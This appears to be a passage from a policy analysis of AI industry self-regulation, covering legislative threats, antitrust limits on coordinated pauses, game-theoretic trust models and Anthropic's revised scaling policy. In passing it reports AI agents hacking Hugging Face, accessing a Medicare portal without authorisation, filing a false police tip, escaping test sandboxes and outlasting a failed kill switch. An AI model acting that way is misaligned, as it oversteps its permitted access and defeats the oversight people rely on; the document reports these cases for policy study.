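*Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Meyer, 2012) describes one of those problems in European freight transport, where the industry was making progress on its own until the European Commission threatened it with legislation.

In the 1990s, lorries, trains, barges and ships in Europe carried goods in many incompatible kinds of container. The standard international container was a poor fit for European pallets. Firms that specialised in moving freight between road and rail met in a technical committee of CEN, the European standards body, to design a better one. In May 1997 they provisionally agreed on its basic dimensions. It could hold up to 33 pallets, compared with at most 25 in the comparable international container, and cranes could lift and stack it.

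In 2003 the Commission proposed to recognise this design as an official European standard. It also hinted that it might later subsidise the unit or make it compulsory, but refused to say which. The industry took the hint seriously because the department responsible had a reputation for imposing legislation.

Firms that had ignored the committee now had a reason to get involved, and road hauliers, barge operators and shipping lines joined the standards work or lobbied against it. The barge operators argued that many of their vessels would fit only three of the wider units side by side instead of four, reducing their capacity by a quarter. The consensus inside CEN broke down and the committee never called a vote. The Council of the EU dropped the proposal after one round of discussion. The European Parliament backed it but narrowed the unit to fit container ships, so it could no longer carry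 the pallets. In March 2008 the Commission withdrew the plan.

Meyer's explanation starts with the small size of the original group, whose members agreed because they wanted similar things and most firms with other preferences had stayed away. The threat of legislation raised the stakes, which drew those firms in. It also moved the decision into a political arena where opponents needed less money and expertise to be heard, and where the Council and the Parliament could each block the result. He concludes that such a threat is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-regulation to succeed.

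The freight case is an exception, but a narrower one than that conclusion implies. In PVC and paper, a law would have burdened the whole industry, and a voluntary scheme offered every firm a way to avoid it. In freight, the threatened law would have made one group's design compulsory for its rivals. The cost *C(L)* was large for barge operators and possibly negative for the firms that had written the standard, so the industry faced no common threat. The committee might also have failed even if the Commission had left it alone, since the industry had still not adopted the design six years after the preliminary agreement.

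Like the freight firms, some AI developers want legislation. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development of AI capabilities in September 2026, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed. A company may sincerely want a rule that also binds its competitors, and the threat of passing such a rule gives that company little reason to volunteer anything extra.

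### How credible the threat was in 2023

The companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 had several reasons to expect regulation. The administration had announced plans for an executive order and legislation. According to CSIS, the European Union was also hurrying to extend its AI Act to generative models, and governments were about to meet at Bletchley.

Congress was a much weaker source of pressure. Its members introduced more than 150 AI bills in 2023 and 2024, and none became law, according to AIPolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*, citing a count by the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute. In hindsight, the chance of a federal statute was close to zero, though companies could not have known that when they signed. The most immediate threat was executive action, but a later president can revoke an executive order.

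That happened in January 2025, when President Trump repealed his predecessor's order on the first day of his second term. His administration also cancelled the requirement that developers share safety test results with the government, and in December 2025 he signed an order aimed at blocking state regulation of AI. An Associated Press report that KSL carried in October 2026 describes these events. The AI companies' 2023 promises stayed in place throughout, much as the PVC industry's promise outlived the threat behind it. But the PVC industry had a tonnage to reach by 2010, while the AI companies had no number or date that could be used to show they had fallen behind.

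### The "self-policing" policy of 2026

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the latest change in mood to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. Administration officials who had dismissed security risks from AI began to speak differently about them. In July, after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for companies that disobey. *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) called the bill's rules the strongest yet proposed at the federal level, but doubted that Congress could pass them without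 weakening them.

It was reasonable to doubt that Congress would legislate. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that no bill in the wider package had reached the House floor. Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation, and Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing their leaders for a vote on a separate AI bill, but the House was about to leave for the election campaign.

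The Accord followed two weeks later. After the signing, Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", and the White House did not directly answer questions about how it would monitor the companies. Trump's praise was not a threat to legislate, and the Accord's single line on legislation commits nobody to a law. Based on the formula alone, we would expect the companies to have offered very little.

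The text they signed only partly supports this. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Associated Press that the 2023 commitments had specific guidelines on tests and transparency reports that the Accord lacks. Yet the Accord adds an outside auditor and a board committee, and both cost money. One explanation is that the companies were responding not only to the president but also to state laws, a bipartisan bill and an election five weeks away. They may also have had market motives, since Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Some critics read the two chief executives' September calls for slower development as an attempt to please investors. If any of the Accord's promises were also meant to please investors, they did not depend on a threat.

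The executive branch can also act without a new statute. After the White House event, the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, said it had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. When Anthropic disclosed that its agents had submitted a false tip to a police website, the White House said that notification and remediation were "not optional". Such statements keep some pressure on the companies, who cannot tell in advance what would trigger action and so cannot easily judge what they would gain by doing more.

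### After the November midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although it would still need Trump's signature. By early December members of Congress had made three major proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Three states had already passed AI laws of their own.

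| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Distinctive content |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Trahan | Proposal | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Proposal | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, possible limits on the growth of capabilities |
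| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, in force from the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

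The election raised the chance that Congress will pass one of these bills, but a bill becomes law only if the president signs it or two-thirds of each house override his veto. The chance of a law is therefore the chance of passage multiplied by the chance that the bill is then signed or the veto overridden. If, for illustration, the election raised the chance of passage from 0.1 to 0.6 and Trump would sign one such bill in five, the chance of a law rises from 0.02 to 0.12. In the worked example, the most a firm would volunteer then rises from 1.4 units to 3.5. The threat of legislation has grown a great deal since September, but the chance of a law is still well below even.

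Delay further weakens the threat of legislation, since most measures in the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after it became law. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the time between generations of models is now "measured in weeks". A company deciding how carefully to test its next model may reasonably ignore a duty that would first apply many generations later.

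The first deadlines under the Accord fell on 3 December, a month after the election. A stronger threat of legislation would explain the timing, but so would the normal schedule of the Super Intelligence Force, which had been working since October.

### The states carried out the threat

California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws, so the credibility of the threat is no longer in question there. CSIS finds an emerging consensus among these laws on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks, as 16 companies had promised to do at Seoul. For the large developers the laws cover, publishing a framework is no longer voluntary. The Accord's requirement of an outside auditor will also add much less to what the law requires once the Illinois audits begin in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Until then, the companies are volunteering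 for audits that no American law requires.

The voluntary commitments thus did not prevent legislation in three states, though the laws are fairly light. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), so the largest fine for a first violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. A firm that cares only about money would count that fine, not the expense of full compliance, as the cost of the law, so it would volunteer little to avoid a similar law elsewhere.

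Congress could also override the state laws. The discussion draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have overridden, for three years, state rules on how companies build AI models, and Trahan's office told Saxena that all three states' frontier safety laws would have become federal matters. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that this clause made it do more harm than good. The three December proposals would all leave stronger state laws in place. A federal law that replaced three state laws with one milder set of duties could burden a developer less than having no federal law, and the developer would then have reason to lobby for the bill instead of making promises to stop it.

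## Capable actors: expertise, organisation and the legal right to cooperate

The threat of legislation gives firms a reason to volunteer, but they must also be able to regulate themselves. A capable actor has knowledge or resources that the others need, or they would have no reason to negotiate with it. It can bind its own organisation, so that when its representative agrees to a test, its engineers run it. It can also act jointly with its peers, which requires some form of organisation and, for commercial rivals, competition law that allows it. The leading AI developers clearly have the knowledge and the money, but how far the law lets them act together is disputed.

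### Why small industries organise more easily

Free riding is less of a problem in a small industry. Suppose a precaution costs one firm 1 and is worth 5 to the whole industry, with the benefit shared in proportion to firm size. In an industry of four equal firms, the firm that pays gets back 1.25, so it gains even if the other three do nothing. With fifty equal firms, it gets back only 0.1 and has no reason to pay. Negotiation is also simpler with fewer firms, because four firms form only 6 pairs that must agree, compared with 1,225 pairs among fifty.

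An association can make up for some of this in a larger industry by giving members one place to negotiate and a staff to collect data and draft rules. In *Self-Regulation by Associations*, Héritier and Eckert (2008) examine when associations do this, again using plastic and paper recycling. They ask whether firms always need the threat of legislation to act through an association, or only when the problem is redistributive, meaning that the solution benefits some members at the expense of others. Members have no reason to block a rule that benefits them all, but those who would lose from a rule can refuse it, and most associations cannot force them to comply. Both recycling industries volunteered under threat, so their experience cannot show what an association would do without one.

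The same distinction applies to cooperation on AI safety. When one developer finds a trick that lets AI agents escape from a test environment, all developers are safer if they know about it. An agreement to slow down, however, is redistributive, because trailing companies give up their chance to catch the leaders, who keep their positions. We therefore expect AI companies to share warnings without much outside help, but to need a government's help to limit their pace.

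### The developers and their associations

The industry already has an association, the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists Amazon and Meta as the other members. The forum pays for independent research through an AI Safety Fund and runs a voluntary arrangement for sharing information, though Felstead found very few public details of how the sharing works. Only four of the six listed members, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed the Accord. The other signatories, xAI and Nvidia, are not on Felstead's list.

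Felstead thinks two companies working directly together can go further than a forum, because they can make binding commitments and exchange technical expertise. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety evaluations on the other's models. A company's tests tend to miss what its developers missed, so a rival's tests are valuable. But the two companies tested only models that were already public, so any fault they found had already reached customers.

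On 15 September 2026 OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body modelled on the organisation that regulates American brokers and investment firms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. By contrast, the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises the brokers' regulator, and federal law obliges most brokers who deal with the public to join it.

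李 relays more of that reporting in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The body would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors, and specify how the companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. The 2023 commitments lack a test of fulfilment, which that last task would provide. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that a new organisation would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes create one mainly to respond to public concern.

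Some evidence suggests that the companies can bind themselves. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused one type of training, slowed its other development and temporarily stopped work on its next model, Astra, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that OpenAI also cancelled a model's release in late September over safety concerns. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Executives can therefore hold back very valuable projects, but their control over the systems themselves is less certain. Fladgate also reports that on 20 September an automated kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand.

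### Who is absent

Chinese developers are the most important absentees. Zhipu.ai signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but no Chinese company appears among the members of the Frontier Model Forum or the signatories of the Accord and the Paris Call. BetaKit notes that the Chinese and American governments have not signed the Paris Call either. Chinese companies have the expertise to build advanced models, so if American companies slowed down alone, Chinese ones could gain on them. The two governments have some contact, and in 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

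Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only partly included. Mistral AI and Hugging Face signed the Paris Call, but 李 reports that SAFA is not expected to cover Meta or many open-source developers in its first round of evaluations, although it could do so later if their models became capable enough. A developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model that other people are running on their own computers, so standards that suit a company with full control of its servers may be impossible for an open-weight developer to meet. Developers who are left out will not be there to object to such standards.

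Smaller firms have mostly taken part as critics. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some fear joint standards would strengthen the largest companies. Civil-society organisations are also scarce, with four signing the Paris Call and none signing the Accord. King Charles III's launch of the Dumfries House Principles on 4 December also drew the familiar companies. The principles call on developers and deployers to share responsibility for foreseeable harms. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the AI executives at Buckingham Palace came from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and the principles are not meant to shape future regulation.

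The people whom AI affects have no representatives of their own in self-regulation. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues that nobody voted for companies to build machines that replace human beings, and that nobody would. He objects to the whole enterprise, so adding a few public representatives to a standards body would not answer him. Americans can at least influence the companies through their legislatures, and three states have passed laws. People elsewhere have less recourse. When an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare portal, the Australians who rely on Medicare had no vote over any government that could easily change how OpenAI works.

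A network that leaves out powerful firms is easier to start but easier to break, as the European freight-container committee found when the firms that had stayed away joined. Something similar may be happening with AI. 李 reports that the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private AI regulator, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first. Those three already want standards and should be able to agree, but Meta and Nvidia have shown that they can obstruct a wider scheme.

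### The proposal to pace the frontier

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the best-known plan for joint action, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September 2026. He gives two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. The first is that AI is speeding up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), which could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) replies that he does not explain how he arrived at this forecast, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards for the test in which the attack began.

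Amodei proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each company gives independent evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Democratic coordination. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
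3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance can be verified.

He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe before moving on, but he does not want training to stop. In 2023, when others first called for a pause, he thought the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now argues that even an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

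The second step is the most demanding for companies. In Holland & Knight's example of what it might involve, a model that could exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer continued. Companies might also limit the computing power they use for training or their use of AI to improve AI. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and mentions government mediation or a waiver of antitrust (competition) law.

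Support came quickly but was more limited than the headlines suggested. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised to admit embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that neither man endorsed the full plan. Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Fladgate reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call, and that Musk suggested rival companies test one another's models before release. Zuckerberg disagreed, saying companies already had strong reasons to move at a safe pace.

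In his original essay, Amodei wanted companies to set standards together while legislation moved slowly through Congress, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. By November his emphasis had shifted towards legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the second step as democratic governments and industry governing the pace of AI together, and sets out five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing.

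### When a pause becomes a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans any contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without hearing any justification. These normally include price fixing and agreements to restrict output, because they so often hurt customers. A promise by rival AI companies to develop or release models more slowly looks like an agreement to restrict output.

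The legal risk of cooperating depends on how the scheme is designed. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a company pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead assessed Alaga and Schuett's four versions of the scheme.

| Version | What the companies do | Antitrust risk |
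|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract to pause when a party's model fails | High, because a court may find it illegal *per se* |
| Mutual auditor | Each signs separately with the same auditor, and pauses if its own or a rival's model fails | Uncertain, because the separate contracts may work like a joint one |
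| Pausing requirement | They obey a law | None from obeying it |

Of the forms of pause that need no new law, one company voluntarily stopping alone is legally the safest but also the weakest, because it hands the lead to a rival. The central difficulty, according to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), is that the steps needed to sustain a pause are also evidence of an agreement between competitors. A pause holds only if the companies commit to it, notify one another, verify that everyone has stopped and punish anyone who has not.

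Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient over AI, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the companies. The Supreme Court has also been more lenient towards some joint restrictions that an industry needs for its product to exist, such as the rules of a sports league. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out whether either argument protected it, and if it lost, it could owe three times the damage it had caused.

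Safety cooperation that leaves each company free to set its own timetable is much easier to defend under antitrust law. Holland & Knight contrasts an agreement to "collectively slow capability development" with one to invest jointly in safety research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives partial protection to joint research. Antitrust law therefore least restricts the cooperation that companies can most easily arrange themselves, such as exchanging warnings, and most restricts limits on pace, where companies also have the strongest reasons to refuse or cheat. A law that required pacing would remove both problems, because compliance would be mandatory and would not count as conspiring with rivals.

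### The lawsuit and the regulators' answer

On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, in a federal court in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They accuse the four companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and want triple damages and a court order to stop it (Stan 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

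The plaintiffs allege an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. They also cite Altman's statement on 14 September that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption, and a statement the next day by the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, and they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

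The replies alone look like weak evidence. Altman agreed with a general aim and promised to admit evaluators, which restricts nobody's output, and Musk expected research to continue at the same speed. Courts do not infer a conspiracy merely because rivals act alike. The weeks of joint work are more awkward for the companies, though OpenAI described it as an effort to write standards. Even if the case fails, it may discourage cooperation. The plaintiffs present Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the danger, so a careful lawyer could conclude that it is safer not to request one.

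Officials have been sceptical about an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", suggesting that it would protect dominant firms from competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any company with a specific concern. Two Biden administration officials broadly agreed. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said existing laws already covered dangerous products, and Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Antitrust Division, said antitrust law did not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. An analysis on the legal site Mondaq collects these positions.

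Amodei had written of a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown. The breadth of that request helps explain the officials' reaction.

Woodward pointed to a precedent, an April 2014 policy statement by the FTC and the Justice Department on sharing information about cyberattacks. The agencies said that companies were unlikely to break antitrust law by exchanging technical facts, such as the signs of an attack, the digital signature of malware or a way to block it. Their assurance did not cover exchanges about prices, output, customers, costs or business plans.

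Much AI safety work would fit this model. If Google told OpenAI how an agent had escaped a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing, it would be sharing something very like a malware signature. If the two then agreed that neither would train a larger model until both had fixed the fault, their agreement would concern output, which the 2014 statement does not cover. Nor does it cover release dates, spending on training or planned capabilities. The statement also describes only how two federal agencies intend to enforce the law, so state attorneys-general and private plaintiffs, such as the four consumers in *Buist*, can still sue.

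Most antitrust specialists seem to favour guidance of this kind over an exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a politically mixed group of experts, and the most common answer was that companies needed no exemption but would benefit from clearer advice. One way to get that advice is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a specific plan. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing routes leave more room for collective safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. SAFA's planned work on incident reports and auditor accreditation could probably go ahead this way, but a joint limit on pace probably could not.

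### Who should write the rules

Ferguson's remark about moats is part of a wider dispute over regulatory capture, where an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. Il Foglio describes the mechanism as raising rivals' costs. A company adopts a costly practice, then asks the government to impose it on everyone else. If evaluators, auditors and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue and 20% for one with $100 million. The larger company would gain an advantage even if its concern for safety were sincere.

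The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* applies the argument to Amodei's plan, warning that only established companies could afford to comply. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* applies it to the Accord, arguing that if Congress turned the four layers into law, the six signatories would already be following rules they had written, while open-weight developers and smaller competitors would face the full cost of catching up. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) accepts that commercial competition can produce a dangerous race, but objects to letting the company that is winning it set the speed. A uniform slowdown would preserve the leader's position, and Amodei presents it as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage.

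The companies' defenders can answer that nobody else knows enough to write workable rules. The developers see failures first and run the largest experiments, and some of those planning SAFA doubt that the government's own testing centre has the resources to keep up. Washington has already relied on this expertise. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, examined a complete federal framework that OpenAI published in June, when officials were still looking for an approach. OpenAI was drafting rules for itself, but part of its proposal was to turn recent and pending state laws, which legislators had written, into federal ones.

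Some of the evidence fits the capture theory badly. Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* notes that Amodei opposes broad federal pre-emption of state laws, although replacing several sets of rules with one mild set is a standard goal of industry lobbying. Anthropic's six-week delay slowed only Anthropic. The largest companies also disagree, as Meta and Nvidia opposed the regulator that their fellow signatories had been seeking. Their opposition does not refute the theory, because Nvidia sells chips to all developers and would lose business if they slowed down, but it does suggest that a company's attitude to regulation depends on what it sells as well as on its size.

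A size threshold would remove much of the burden on newcomers. Under New York's revenue threshold, for example, a start-up that earns $100 million a year would pay nothing. A threshold based on a model's capabilities would protect newcomers less, because a small company with a very strong model could cross it. It therefore matters a lot who sets the threshold, and under the current plan SAFA would decide which models need evaluation. One of the Chamber's experts warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

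Both sides can be right, because the companies that know most about the technology also gain most from shaping the rules. Europe's energy forum did better at technical guidelines than at sharing out costs, which suggests that developers could design the tests for dangerous capabilities while a public authority decides which companies must take them and what happens if they fail. The plan for SAFA would also let the industry choose the models, although its founders have not yet settled who may join.

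## Trust among competitors, and between companies and governments

Even if antitrust law let AI developers agree on a slower pace, each would still have to believe that the others were keeping to it. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, and it can't easily see what those rivals are training.

### Where trust comes from

A company may trust a rival because it has calculated that the rival gains by keeping its word, or because the rival has usually kept its word over years of dealings between them.

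Calculated trust can exist without goodwill, but each side must be able to estimate what the other gains and loses, see whether the other has complied, and expect it to lose more from a breach than it would gain. If a new product makes cheating profitable, the trust disappears.

Trust from experience can survive such a change, but it takes longer to build. The parties have to deal with each other repeatedly, on terms clear enough for each to tell whether the other kept them. Some promises must also have been hard to keep, because a firm that keeps an easy promise reveals nothing about how it will behave under pressure. Governments, unions and employers in Western Europe had decades to build the trust that Torfing and Sørensen describe. AI developers have made joint promises only since July 2023. The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025 are a rare case of two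 developers inspecting each other's work.

### A two-firm example

Suppose two firms each choose whether to restrain their development or to race. The table gives one firm's payoff, in arbitrary units, for each combination of choices.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **Firm races** | 3 in the mild version, 5 in the harsh version | 2 |

In the mild version, neither firm wants to cheat on a rival that restrains, because 4 is more than 3. But a firm that restrains while its rival races gets nothing. If *q* is the probability that the rival restrains, restraint is the better choice when

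4*q* ≥ 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), which means *q* ≥ 2/3

A firm will therefore choose restraint only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too. If it is only 60% sure, it expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it races, although both firms would be better off if neither did. Better information can solve this problem without punishment. An outside auditor's report would be enough if it raised each firm's confidence above two-thirds.

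In the harsh version the condition becomes 4*q* ≥ 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), which no probability satisfies. Even a firm that is certain its rival will show restraint gains 1 by racing, so restraint requires a penalty. If any signatory that races loses *f*, restraint is at least as good as racing when *q* ≥ 2 − *f*. A penalty of 1 only makes a firm that is certain of its rival's restraint indifferent. A penalty of 1.5 makes restraint better for a firm that is more than half sure, and a penalty above 2 makes it better whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, each of these penalties has to double.

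Repeated dealing can deter cheating without the fine. Suppose the firms face the harsh version round after round, and each will race permanently once the other has raced. The first to cheat gains 1 in that round, then loses 2 in every later round, because it earns 2 instead of 4. If the chance of another round is always *d*, the firm can expect *d*/(1 − *d*) more rounds, so it can't expect to gain by cheating if *d* is at least one-third. Most industries would easily meet that condition. But an AI developer that expects its next model to give it a permanent lead would put *d* close to zero, so the prospect of future dealings would hardly restrain it.

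Suppose a third company never signed and races regardless. When both signatories restrain, it takes *t* from each by winning their customers, but it takes nothing from firms that race. In the mild version, each signatory will now restrain only if it believes the other will too, with probability *q* ≥ 2/(3 − *t*). If *t* is 0.5, the required confidence rises from 67% to 80%, and if *t* is 1, it rises to certainty. If *t* is above 1, even complete trust is not enough, and the signatories also need a penalty for racing. If *t* is above 2, they earn less by restraining together than by racing together, so neither would agree to such a penalty.

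### Pledges and penalties in a simulated race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) covers a similar game in a simulated population of companies. Pairs of companies race to complete about 100 development steps. At each step a company can work safely, which costs 1 and moves it forward at speed 1, or unsafely, which costs nothing and moves it at speed 1.5. The winner takes a prize of 10,000, or the two share it if they tie. A company that skips precautions may suffer a disaster that wipes out its earnings. Companies tend to copy whichever strategy earns more, and the analysis covers which strategies become common in the long run.

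With a 50% risk of disaster, the payoffs resemble the harsh version of the two-firm example. Two safe companies earn about 51 each per step under the paper's formula, and two unsafe ones earn 38.5 each. When an unsafe company faces a safe one, the unsafe company earns about 76 and the safe one earns less than 1.

Han and colleagues then compare two remedies, a blanket penalty on all unsafe work and a voluntary pledge that takes effect only if both companies in a pair make it. If a company pledges and then works unsafely, either its rival or an outside institution slows it down. A rival that does this also loses some speed. A company that declines to pledge can work unsafely without a penalty.

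| Risk of disaster | With no rule | With a blanket penalty | With pledges and a penalty for breaking them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 33% | Unsafe work, which earns the companies more overall | Strong, cheap penalties suppress risks worth taking | Companies decline to pledge and take the risks openly |
| About 33% to 78% | Unsafe work, though safe work would earn more overall | Much unsafe work remains if penalties are inefficient | Less unsafe work |
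| Above about 78% | Safe work | Safe work | Safe work |

Pledges do better in the middle row because the successful companies work safely with a partner that has also pledged, punish it if it cheats, and race against anyone who declines. A company that refuses to sign therefore can't exploit a careful rival. In the top row, the advantage is that a regulator doesn't need to know the risk in advance, which is hard with a new technology.

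These results depend on the penalty. When punishing a cheat hurts the punisher a lot and the cheat only a little, some companies begin to pledge without intending to comply. In the model, only signing is voluntary, but under the AI commitments made since 2023, compliance is voluntary too.

Several simplifications also favour the pledge. The calculations cover only races between two companies. Han and colleagues expect the same broad results with more, but leave pledges among larger groups to future work. A real developer competes with everyone at once, using the same model, so it can't be careful only towards signatories. Cheating in the simulation is also always noticed. Most importantly, a disaster destroys only the careless company's earnings and harms nobody else. If it harmed bystanders too, society would want precautions at much lower levels of risk, which would weaken the argument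 that blanket rules go too far.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which had tied stricter safeguards to danger thresholds since 2023, provided the clearest test of trust among AI developers. In May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment" not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

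Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. The earlier policy also required strong protection against state-backed theft of model weights for more capable models, but Anthropic now only recommends this for the industry.

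In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that it is high either. Longer laboratory studies finish only after stronger models have come out.
- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
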